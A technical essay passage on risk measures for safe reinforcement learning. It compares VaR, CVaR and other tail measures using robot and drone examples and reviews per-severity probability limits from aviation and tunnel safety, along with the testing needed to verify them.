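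When outcomes are uncertain, applying the fixed order still requires probabilities. An injury is possible at either landing place, so the drone has to compare the chances of one, and it correctly chooses the car park. But suppose landing there were certain to damage a car and had a 0.0099% chance of injuring someone, while the playing field had a 0.0100% chance and no cars. Under the fixed order, the drone would still choose the car park, damaging a car on every landing to prevent an average of one injury per million landings. This does less harm only if an injury is more than a million times as bad as a damaged car.

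## Value at risk and the average of the worst outcomes

A fixed order of priorities doesn't work when a drone has to compare small probabilities of different harms. Banks have a similar problem with trading losses, which are usually small but occasionally ruinous. For years, regulators based the capital a bank must hold on value at risk (VaR), a loss threshold that the bank has a chosen probability of staying within. In the 2010s the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace VaR in its rules on trading losses with expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. It did so mainly because VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. A bank that would lose €10 million on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that would lose €10 billion.

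Reinforcement learning researchers usually call expected shortfall "conditional value at risk" (CVaR), and several have trained agents to keep it low. This can make an agent avoid rare disasters, but only if a disaster already counts as a larger loss than a mishap.

### Two measures of the worst 5%

Let Z be the harm done in an episode and α the worst fraction of interest, such as 0.05. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, give standard definitions of both measures, which in this notation are

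$$\mathrm{VaR}=\min\{z:\Pr(Z\le z)\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}$$

where (Z − ν)⁺ is the amount by which Z exceeds ν, or zero if it doesn't. The second formula does not look like an average, but it equals the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the two warehouse policies, with a scrape counted as 1 and an injury as 1,000, the results are:

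| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.10 | 10.02 |
| VaR at 95% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 1 | 200.4 |

Policy A does no harm in 90% of episodes, so the 95% mark falls among the scrapes and its VaR is 1. Policy B does no harm in 97% of episodes, so its VaR is 0. The worst 5% of A's episodes are all scrapes. B's worst 5% are the 1% with an injury, the 2% with a scrape and another 2% in which nothing happens:

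$$\frac{0.01\times1000+0.02\times1+0.02\times0}{0.05}=200.4$$

Some papers define CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR. That works for continuous losses, but B's VaR is 0, so the average would cover every episode and come to only 10.02.

B, the policy that injures people, scores better on VaR, and its VaR would still be 0 if an injury counted as a million. VaR also depends heavily on the chosen probability. B's VaR is 0 at 95%, 1 at 98% and 1,000 at 99.5%. Requiring a VaR of 0 at 95% is the same as requiring a failure probability of at most 5%, and Chow and colleagues call any limit on VaR a chance constraint. The limit on the feed tank's failures was therefore also a limit on VaR.

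VaR can also hide risk when a designer assesses machines one at a time. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of scraping a shelf, and each scrape counts as a loss of 1. Each robot has a VaR of 0 at the 95% level, but the pair has a VaR of 1 because the chance that at least one of them scrapes a shelf is 7.84%. The CVaR of a combined loss, by contrast, never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs.

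CVaR can distinguish between policies with almost the same expected harm. For example, B has a CVaR of 200.4, while the policy from the first section that scrapes ten shelves in every episode has a CVaR of 10. But CVaR doesn't reflect differences outside the worst 5% of outcomes. A policy that did 200 units of harm in every episode would have a slightly lower CVaR than B, although its expected harm is about 20 times as high.

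For rare failures, CVaR adds less than it seems to. If harm occurs in no more than a fraction α of episodes, all of it falls within the worst fraction, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\alpha}$$

When policies cause harm in no more than 5% of episodes, CVaR over the worst 5% equals expected harm multiplied by 20, so it ranks them in the same order as expected harm. Both routes of the arm that carries boxes past a worker meet this condition. A designer who wants more caution than expected harm provides has to choose a worst fraction smaller than the probability of failure.

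### Worst case, variance and exponential utility

The strictest of the older methods scores a policy by its worst possible return. García and Fernández reproduce an example that Matthias Heger published in 1994, which compares two policies. Apart from a small amount that both earn, the first has an expected return of 311 and the second 310. The first policy's return can fall to 44, while the second's is always 310. An agent that maximises the average return chooses the first policy for one extra point, while an agent that maximises the worst return chooses the second.

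The worst case doesn't depend on how likely it is. Policy B's worst outcome is an injury, whether the chance of one is 1% or one in a billion. Heger's learning rule keeps the lower of its old and new estimates of an action's value, so a single bad outcome permanently lowers the estimate. Chris Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a simulated cliff and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. He also tried a compromise, a weighted average of the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, it was about as pessimistic as Heger's rule, though the agent sometimes reached its goal. Heger proposed ignoring returns that occur with a probability below α, which is close to VaR.

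Another approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. This penalises unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones, and García and Fernández warn that variance can underestimate rare but severe losses. The approach also misses any harm that the return does not include, as in the feed tank case.

Exponential utility gives large losses disproportionate weight. For a loss Z, the measure is

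$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big]$$

For small positive β, this measure is approximately the expected loss plus β/2 times the variance. For returns instead of losses, a negative β makes the agent cautious. β is hard to choose. Policy B scores 17 with β = 0.001, 540 with β = 0.01 and 954 with β = 0.1, while Policy A scores about 0.1 in each case. The same values of β would have different effects if the designer changed the unit of harm.

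CVaR's setting, α, is easier to explain because "the worst 5% of episodes" means the same thing whatever units the outcomes are measured in. CVaR also connects two of the other criteria, since it equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches zero.

### Training on the costliest episodes

Chow and colleagues developed algorithms that minimise an expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a cost below a limit. They relied on the formula with ν, which turns CVaR into an ordinary average with one extra unknown. After each batch of episodes, their simplest algorithm makes three changes:

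- It raises the threshold ν if more than a fraction α of the episodes cost at least ν, and lowers it if fewer did. The threshold therefore settles at the VaR.
- It adjusts the policy to reduce the average cost plus a penalty for the amount by which episodes exceed ν. Episodes below ν incur no penalty.
- It raises the weight on that penalty if the estimated CVaR is above the limit, and lowers it otherwise.

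The threshold changes fastest and the penalty weight slowest, so each quantity can adapt to the slower ones. Chow and colleagues proved that the process converges to a locally optimal policy, which no small change would improve.

They tested the algorithms on a buyer who can purchase an item now or pay a small charge to wait, for up to 20 steps. At each step, the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. One set of algorithms had to keep the average of the worst 5% of costs at 3 or below, and another had to keep the probability of a cost of 3 or more at 5% or below. The table shows results from 10,000 test runs of each trained policy. The first three rows use the algorithm just described and variants of it. The last three use actor-critic methods, which also learn to predict future costs.

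| Method | Average cost | VaR at 95% | CVaR over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, limit on probability | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Policy gradient, limit on CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, limit on probability | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |
| Actor-critic, limit on CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |

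The fifth row shows the weakness that led the Basel Committee to abandon VaR. The actor-critic agent met its limit on probability and lowered its VaR from 3.220 to 2.300, but the average of its worst 5% of costs rose from 3.331 to 4.006. With a limit on CVaR, the average of the worst 5% fell by 34% and the overall average cost rose by 21%. The policy gradient methods do not show this contrast because both limits led to nearly the same policy. That policy was more cautious than necessary, with a CVaR of 2 where 3 was allowed and an average cost 70% higher than without a limit. Chow and colleagues attribute the unused allowance to the algorithm settling on a local optimum.

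A second test, on choosing advertisements for returning website visitors, is harder to interpret. One agent with a CVaR limit averaged 0.287 clicks per visitor, but its reported VaR was 1.795. If 95% of visitors gave at least 1.795 clicks, the average could not be that low.

### The worst tenth of a robot's episodes

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, applied CVaR to robots in Safety Gym. Their "worst-case soft actor-critic" estimates the average and the variance of the cost still to come from each state and action. If future costs are normally distributed, these two numbers determine CVaR. Over the worst 10%, it is

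$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\text{average}+1.755\times\text{standard deviation}$$

When this estimate is above the cost limit, the algorithm increases its penalty on cost.

In the main test, a point robot drove to a goal past fixed hazards. Each step in a hazard counted as 1 toward a limit of 15 per episode. Yang and colleagues trained three policies with each method and tested each policy on 100 episodes.

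| Method | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| Limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on the worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on the worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on the worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its average cost met that limit, but its worst episodes were two and a half times as costly as those of an agent with no safety term. Only the most cautious version of the new method brought the cost of the worst 10% of episodes below 15, and that version's average return was negative.

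The figures also show that CVaR adds little when costs are concentrated in a few episodes. Ten times the average cost is 143 for the agent with a limit on its average, 18 for the agent with a limit on the worst 50% and 14 for the most cautious agent. These are almost exactly the costs in the third column, so nearly all the unsafe steps occurred in a tenth of the episodes. For such policies, keeping the worst 10% below 15 is the same as keeping the average below 1.5. For any loss that is never negative, CVaR can't exceed the average divided by α, so a designer can guarantee that a CVaR limit is met by setting a strict enough limit on the average.

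The normal distribution is a doubtful model of rare, severe losses. Policy B has an average harm of 10.02 and a standard deviation of 99.5. The normal formula puts the average harm in its worst 5% of outcomes at 215, close to the true 200.4. For the worst 1%, the formula gives 275, while the true figure is 1,000. In the 2023 follow-up *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation can underestimate cost. They compared this approximation with a method that estimates the quantiles of the cost distribution directly, and found that agents using the quantile method were more conservative.

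The original algorithm has a second weakness, which better estimates of the distribution do not remove. It sets its penalty according to its own estimate of risk, so if it underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes this problem, and its algorithm instead adjusts the penalty using the costs of completed episodes.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five established algorithms that limit only the average cost. On three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the worst 10% of episodes had average costs of 110 to 455, which is 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the usual reporting of average cost would have shown that they were unsafe. The exception, a policy trained with constrained policy optimisation, had an average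 cost of 19 across all episodes and 139 across its worst 10%.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on two of the tasks. In one, the agent could see how much of its budget remained, and another penalised its estimated CVaR. As they tightened the constraints, the return approached zero before the average of the worst 10% came close to the budget. On the simpler task, that average stayed above about 130.

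Their own controller kept the worst 10% of outcomes within budget in every training run on three of four tasks where simulated runners had to obey a speed limit, but on none of four navigation tasks. The CVaR penalty was not essential on the running tasks, since a version that penalised average cost also stayed within budget on the two where they tried it.

Their explanation is that an agent can control its worst episodes only if episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. Such episodes were easy for the runners to achieve, but not for the robots in cluttered spaces. In one comparison, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes rose from 40.9 with one hazard to 176.9 with eight and 397.2 with sixteen. The return stayed near 27 up to eight hazards, then fell to 6.8 with sixteen. The result with two hazards broke the pattern, and the evidence is weak because each setting had only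 one training run.

### When the loss is only 0 or 1

Both sets of robot experiments used indicator costs, which mark each step only as safe or unsafe. CVaR therefore averaged over the episodes with the most unsafe steps, which were not necessarily the most harmful. This limitation is clearest when the designer gives a whole episode a single label, as in the feed tank example.

Let Z be 1 if the episode contains a failure and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of failure. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α consists entirely of failures, so its average is 1. If p is smaller, failures make up a share p/α of the worst fraction and the remaining episodes contribute nothing. Therefore

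$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big)$$

The formula with ν gives the same answer. For ν between 0 and 1, the expression to be minimised is

$$\nu+\frac{p(1-\nu)}{\alpha}=\frac p\alpha+\nu\Big(1-\frac p\alpha\Big)$$

This expression is linear in ν, so its minimum is at an endpoint. If p < α, the minimum is p/α, at ν = 0. If p > α, the minimum is 1, at ν = 1.

The same limitation applies to every other measure that depends only on the distribution of losses. If a loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, p determines the whole distribution. Any such measure therefore gives the same value to two policies with the same p. The table applies six measures to the warehouse policies when a scrape and an injury both count as 1.

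| Measure | Formula | Policy A (p = 0.10) | Policy B (p = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | p | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| VaR at 95% | 0 if p ≤ 0.05, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | min(1, p/0.05) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 1 if p > 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.029 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | log(1 + 1.718p) | 0.159 | 0.050 |

Five of the six measures rate B as safer and the sixth, the worst case, is a tie, although A never injures anyone. Greater aversion to risk only makes the two policies look equally safe, since both have a CVaR of 1 over the worst 1% of episodes. Any measure that never falls as failures become more likely will rate B at least as safe as A. Variance does fall once p exceeds 0.5, but this makes it a worse measure of risk, because a policy that fails every time has a variance of zero.

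A limit on CVaR also becomes a limit on probability. If d is less than 1, requiring CVaR to be at most d means requiring

$$p\le\alpha d$$

For example, a failure rate limit of 0.2 among the worst 5% of episodes allows an overall failure probability of up to 1%. A designer could impose that 1% limit directly, without a separate calculation for the worst episodes.

CVaR can still be useful when costs are indicators. When an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps, as in Safety Gym, CVaR can distinguish policies with the same average cost. Over the worst 10% of episodes, the steady policy described earlier has a CVaR of 25 and the concentrated one has a CVaR of 250. But CVaR then measures only how many unsafe steps the worst episodes contain, not how much harm they do.

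The result also does not cover measures that use information beyond the loss. For example, a designer could record what kind of failure occurred in each episode and compare the worst kinds separately, but that would reintroduce severity.

### Scoring severity before measuring the tail

A designer should decide how to grade severity before choosing a risk measure, as an example from workplace safety shows. Tewari and Paiva (2022), in *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, grade injuries on six levels, from no injury at level 0 to one death at level 4 and several deaths at level 5. They assign the levels losses of 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. They measure risk as the expected loss from each hazard, but note that VaR and CVaR can be calculated from the same distribution. If they had recorded only whether an accident occurred, neither VaR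 nor CVaR could have distinguished a cut finger from a death.

They call the loss values "rather arbitrary", apart from their steep rise. CVaR is arbitrary in the same way because it is calculated from such values. If a scrape counts as 1 unit of harm and an injury as h units, policy B has a CVaR of 0.2h + 0.4 over its worst 5%, while A's is 1. CVaR therefore ranks A as safer if an injury is worse than three scrapes, whereas expected harm does so only if an injury is worse than eight.

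Rare injuries make CVaR hard to estimate. Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy on 100 episodes, so each estimate for the worst 10% is an average of only ten episodes. If a tester ran policy B 100 times, the worst 5% would be five episodes. About 37% of such tests would have no injury, and the estimated CVaR would then be about 0.4. With one injury it would be about 200, and with two about 400. The tester would need roughly 10,000 episodes, with about 100 injuries, to reduce the standard error to around 10%. A simulator can supply that many episodes, and Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated runs to train their buyer, but nobody could collect 100 real injuries for this purpose.

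The shortage of data affects training too. Chow and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy, which simulates more of the bad episodes and then corrects for their true frequency. This requires knowing how the bad episodes arise. Assuming a normal distribution instead uses every episode, but for policy B it would miss most of the harm in the worst 1%.

Tewari and Paiva's data also include the worst injury that each incident could have caused, which a safety manager records alongside the actual injury. A heavy load that falls next to a worker counts as level 0 for actual harm, but perhaps as level 4 for potential harm. A warehouse operator could score the robot's near-collisions in the same way and learn about severe accidents before one occurs. These scores depend on judgement, but under a yes-or-no label, a near-collision would not count as a failure.

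### A plan the agent would later reject

CVaR can also give an agent preferences that change during an episode. Suppose a warehouse robot finds an aisle blocked in 10% of episodes, and nothing goes wrong in the other 90%. When the aisle is blocked, the robot can squeeze past, which always scrapes three shelves, or take a detour, which has a 10% chance of doing 20 units of harm and otherwise does none.

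| CVaR over the worst 10% | Squeeze past | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at the start | 3 | 2 |
| Judged at the blocked aisle | 3 | 20 |

At the start, the robot should plan to take the detour if the aisle is blocked. Blocked aisles account for the whole worst 10% of episodes, and the detour does 20 units of harm in a tenth of those, for an average of 2. Once the robot reaches the blocked aisle, the worst 10% of outcomes from the detour all do 20 units of harm, so it should squeeze past instead. The choice changes because the worst 10% is now taken from a smaller set of possibilities, even though the robot has learned nothing that it hadn't allowed for in the plan.

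An agent can avoid this reversal by sticking to the original plan. The optimal policy under a CVaR limit can depend on the cost accumulated so far, as well as on the current state and the time. Chow and colleagues therefore add the remaining cost budget to the state. It starts at the threshold ν, decreases with every cost, and leads to a final penalty if it falls below zero. The agent then judges each action by its effect on the worst fraction of whole episodes, as seen from the start. The disadvantage is that two robots in the same position may behave differently because one accumulated more cost earlier in its episode.

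Another solution, called nested CVaR, is to apply CVaR again at every step. The robot first evaluates the aisle, finds that squeezing past scores 3 and the detour 20, and uses those scores when planning from the start. It chooses to squeeze past both times. However, its plan now depends on the worst 10% of the worst 10%, or 1% of all episodes. Over many steps, this can come close to planning for the worst case, with the pessimism that Gaskett found on his simulated cliff.

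Yang and colleagues also reassess their robots' risk at each step, constraining the CVaR of future costs from each state without tracking past costs. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this differs from the CVaR of whole episodes, so an agent that controls one does not necessarily control the other.

Expected harm doesn't have this problem. At the blocked aisle, the detour has an expected harm of 2 and squeezing past has 3. From the start, the figures are 0.2 and 0.3, so the robot prefers the detour at both times. A designer who thinks this is too tolerant of the severe outcome can raise that outcome's harm score above 30, and the robot will then prefer squeezing past at both times.

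## Separate probability limits for each severity class in aviation

Expected harm and CVaR both need a figure for how many scraped shelves are as bad as one injury, but aircraft regulators avoid such comparisons by setting a separate probability limit for each class of failure. The worse the consequences, the lower the limit. A manufacturer has to meet every limit, so making minor faults rarer can't make up for too high a probability of a crash.

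### Limits per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this approach to the systems on large passenger aircraft. The limits apply to "failure conditions", which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and on people. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) uses the same terms as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and gives the following figures.

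| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

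The average covers all the hours that all aircraft of one type will ever fly, so 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence per billion flight hours. The limits are orders of magnitude, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability of twice the limit for a major failure condition and three times the limit for the two worst classes. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failure conditions.

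The top figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should have a probability below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard turned out to be impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

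$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

Regulators based the 10⁻⁹ limit on an accident record and a guess about how many catastrophic failure conditions an aircraft has, so they didn't have to decide how much worse a crash is than an injury. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each just within its limit, would have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, ten times what the British regulators intended. The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to use the same 10⁻⁹ limit for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

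With narrow exceptions, a design that meets the probability limit must also ensure that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. The FAA also rejects a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It sets no probability limits for emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations differ too much for anyone to estimate the probabilities. Instead, it requires particular design features.

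### Fires in a road tunnel

Engineers in other industries also set a tolerable frequency for each class of consequence. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) uses this method to decide how reliable a tunnel's automatic smoke extraction must be. The required reliability is given as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, where a higher level requires a lower probability that the equipment fails when needed.

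The tunnel has 0.7 fires a year. The severity of each fire depends on which of ten subsystems, such as heat detectors and ventilation, are working at the time. Jahanian adjusted the project's figures for confidentiality but kept them realistic.

| Class | People affected | Tolerable fires per year | If extraction fails 10% of the time | If it fails 0.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.00098 |
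| Major | Permanent disabilities | 0.01 | 0.0103 | 0.0083 |
| Moderate | Hospital treatment | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Minor | Medical treatment | 1 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Insignificant | First aid | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the smoke extraction has a failure rate of 10%, the tunnel exceeds its limits for the two worst severity classes. A rate of 0.4% meets the limits for all five classes, which puts the smoke extraction at SIL 2.

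Jahanian also describes an alternative that multiplies each frequency by a severity weight and compares the total with a single budget. He does not apply it to the tunnel, but his model has enough detail to do so. Suppose the weights rise tenfold with each class, from 1 for first aid to 10,000 for deaths. The tolerable frequencies, weighted this way, add up to a budget of 50. The tunnel would meet that budget even if its smoke extraction failed 1.3% of the time, which is only SIL 1. Fatal fires would then occur about 0.0032 times a year, more than three times the separate limit for deaths. This fits within the budget because the model has no fires in the first-aid class, so that class's unused allowance is available for deaths.

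The table also shows a weakness of limiting each class separately. Better smoke extraction raises the frequency of minor fires from 0.64 to 0.67, because some fires that would have killed people now do less harm. If the limit for minor fires were 0.65, this improvement would break it. Limiting the frequency of fires that are minor *or worse* avoids the problem, since that frequency stays at 0.7.

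### One constraint per class

The same idea carries over to reinforcement learning. Number the severity classes from 1 upwards and let K be the worst class that occurs in an episode, or 0 if nothing goes wrong. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R\mid\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(K\ge k\mid\pi)\le\delta_k\ \text{ for every class } k$$

where δ_k is the highest acceptable probability of a consequence in class k or worse. On Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, these limits form a descending staircase that the curve must stay below. They also cap the total for each class, whereas the FAA's figures apply to one failure condition at a time.

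Many existing algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes can handle these limits because they accept several costs. The cost for class k is 1 the first time an episode reaches that class or a worse one, and 0 at every other step. The expected total of this cost is the probability that the constraint limits, as in the feed tank example. Unlike in that example, the episode must continue after a mild failure, and the state must include the worst class reached so far, so that an agent that has just scraped a shelf still has a reason to avoid hitting somebody.

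For the warehouse robot, a designer might allow a probability of 0.15 for any failure and 0.0001 for an injury.

| | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Injury | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Policy B has fewer accidents but exceeds the injury limit a hundredfold. This result doesn't depend on how much worse an injury is than a scrape.

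Unlike separate limits, a single weighted cost lets a robot offset severe harms by avoiding minor ones. Suppose a scrape costs 1, an injury costs 1,000 and the budget is 0.15 per episode. A robot that scrapes a shelf in 10% of episodes has 0.05 left, which allows five injuries in 100,000 episodes. If it stops scraping shelves, the budget allows fifteen, so avoiding 10,000 scrapes makes room for ten more injuries.

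Weighting the classes also requires more information than their order provides. Suppose one robot always does class 2 harm, while another does class 1 harm half the time and class 3 harm the other half. If the classes count as 1, 2 and 3, both robots average 2. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the averages are 10 and 50.5. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore rules out averaging harms that can only be ranked. It instead estimates the probability of reaching each severity level or worse, without combining the results into an overall score. Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions.

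Separate limits can also resolve the drone examples that were difficult for hard constraints. With limits of 3% for any failure and 0.02% for an injury, the drone that has lost a motor may land in the car park but not on the playing field, where an injury is more likely. In the variant where landing in the car park was certain to damage a car and the chances of injury were almost equal, the same limits allow the drone to land only on the field. If neither place met both limits, the drone would need another rule to choose between them.

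A supporter of weighted costs can object that the limits rule out sensible trade-offs. One robot might injure someone in 9 episodes out of 100,000 and scrape shelves in 14,000. Another might injure someone in 11 and never scrape anything. The limits allow only the first robot, although choosing it means 7,000 scrapes for each injury avoided. Many people would accept that trade-off, but a designer who would not should use weights or a looser injury limit.

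An agent also gains nothing by being safer than the limits require. If two policies meet the limits, the agent selects the one with the higher return, even if that policy injures someone in 9 episodes out of 100,000 and the other never does. A designer who cares about that difference has to tighten the limit or add a penalty for injuries to the reward, and the penalty again sets an exchange rate between injuries and return.

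### Cox's objections to risk matrices

The FAA illustrates its limits with a diagram that plots probability against severity and separates an acceptable region from an unacceptable one. This is a simple risk matrix. Most risk matrices divide both likelihood and severity into categories and give each combination a rating, such as low, medium or high. Many organisations use them to decide which hazards to deal with first.

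In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox argued that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as in most of the cases above.

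A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the error. Suppose a failure counts as likely if its probability is above 1% and as severe if it does more than 100 units of harm. A failure with a 1.1% chance of doing 101 units of harm is both likely and severe, so it is rated high. A failure with a 0.9% chance of doing 10,000 units is severe but unlikely, so it is rated only medium, even though its expected harm is 90 units and the first failure's is about 1.1.

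Separate probability limits avoid part of this problem. They keep a probability such as 0.9% as a number instead of replacing it with a less precise label such as "unlikely". They are also used only to decide whether a policy is acceptable, whereas Cox's objections are strongest when managers use a matrix to rank hazards or divide a safety budget between them.

But the severity classes still cause errors, because all harms within a class count equally. If a broken finger and a death both count as injuries, the warehouse limits rule out a robot that breaks a finger in 20 out of 100,000 episodes but allow one that kills somebody in 9 out of 100,000. A designer can fix this by giving deaths their own class with a stricter limit, but an episode that kills one person would still count the same as one that kills ten.

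A failure's probability limit can depend heavily on where the boundaries between classes are drawn. In the FAA's scheme, a failure that kills one passenger can count as hazardous, while one that kills two is catastrophic and must be a hundred times rarer. The same limit applies to a failure that kills 300. The FAA's classes have also changed since 1982, when its guidance put major and hazardous failures in one category. The agency made "hazardous" a separate class in its regulations only with *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

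Weights don't have such jumps, since a slightly worse injury can be given a slightly larger weight. However, an uncertain weight affects every comparison between mild and severe failures. An uncertain class boundary affects only the failures close to it, so a scraped shelf and a broken leg would still clearly belong in different classes.

### Three divided by the limit

A limit is useful only if someone can show that a policy meets it. Suppose a policy's true probability of injuring someone is δ. The probability that it completes n independent test episodes without an injury is

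$$(1-\delta)^n\approx e^{-\delta n}$$

If the probability of an injury in each episode is δ, the chance of seeing no injuries in n episodes falls to 5% when n is about 3/δ. A tester who sees no injuries in that many episodes can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true probability is below δ. Srivastava gives exact figures of 29, 299 and 2,995 trials for limits of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001. Showing that the warehouse robot meets its injury limit of 0.0001 requires about 30,000 episodes without an injury.

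One injury during the test raises the required number of episodes to about 47,000, and a robot that meets the limit may well cause one. A robot whose true injury probability is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without an injury. For a 90% chance, its injury probability would have to be about 1/28 of the limit. Rejecting a bad policy takes far less testing. Policy B, for example, has a 95% chance of injuring someone within 300 episodes.

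After 10,000 episodes without an injury, the tester can say only that the probability of an injury is below 0.0003. Srivastava would call the claim that the robot meets its limit "unresolved", and he does not allow full deployment while a claim about a serious consequence is unresolved. He also requires the designer to choose the limit before the test, so nobody can loosen it to fit the results.

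Aircraft manufacturers cannot verify a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by direct testing, because that would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. They instead estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent channels each have a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ of failing in a given hour, the probability that both fail in that hour is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Testing one channel to the 3 × 10⁻⁵ level takes about 100,000 hours.

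A robot designer can divide the problem in a similar way by adding an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the learned policy. If the policy makes a dangerous movement in at most 1% of episodes, and the stop fails to prevent an injury in at most 1% of those, the probability of an injury is at most 0.0001 per episode. Testing each 1% limit takes about 300 trials without a failure, instead of the 30,000 needed to test the 0.0001 limit directly, but the tester can then be only 90% confident that both 1% limits hold.

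This works only if the tester tries the stop on the dangerous movements the policy actually makes. A dirty camera might cause both the policy and the stop to miss a person. If the tester checks each part separately and doesn't know how their failures are related, the probability that both fail could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the limit. Srivastava uses this more cautious figure unless someone has shown that two safeguards fail independently.

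All these calculations assume that the test episodes resemble real use and that the policy stays the same. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a system that keeps learning may later make different decisions. The 30,000 episodes would then be evidence about a policy the robot no longer uses. Simulation makes the episodes easier to run, but Bragg and Habli warn about the gap between simulated and real environments. If a simulator gets people's movements wrong, 30,000 safe episodes could be very weak evidence that the robot is safe in real use.

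### Acceptable to whom

Bragg and Habli outline an argument that a developer could use to justify deploying a reinforcement learning system. Its main claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", and they insist that the developer define this term by asking who will use the system, who else it will affect, and what those people would accept. They also want risks and benefits to be shared fairly. In the warehouse, the owner gains from faster deliveries while the people who walk the aisles bear the risk of injury, so the owner shouldn't set the injury limit alone.

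Bragg and Habli argue that too many safety constraints can make a system less safe overall, and the arm that carries boxes past a worker shows how this could happen. A limit of 1.5% on any failure would rule out the long route because of dropped boxes but allow the short one, on which the arm strikes the worker far more often. Unless the designer also limits strikes, the stricter rule on mild failures leads to more injuries.

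The people affected also need to know what a limit means in practice. If 50 robots each complete 100 episodes a day, an injury probability of 0.0001 per episode permits an average of one injury every two days. To keep injuries to one in ten years, the limit would have to be about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per episode. To show by direct testing that the robots met this limit, the whole fleet would have to run for 30 years, or about 55 million episodes, without an injury.

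## Probability and severity of injury in automated driving

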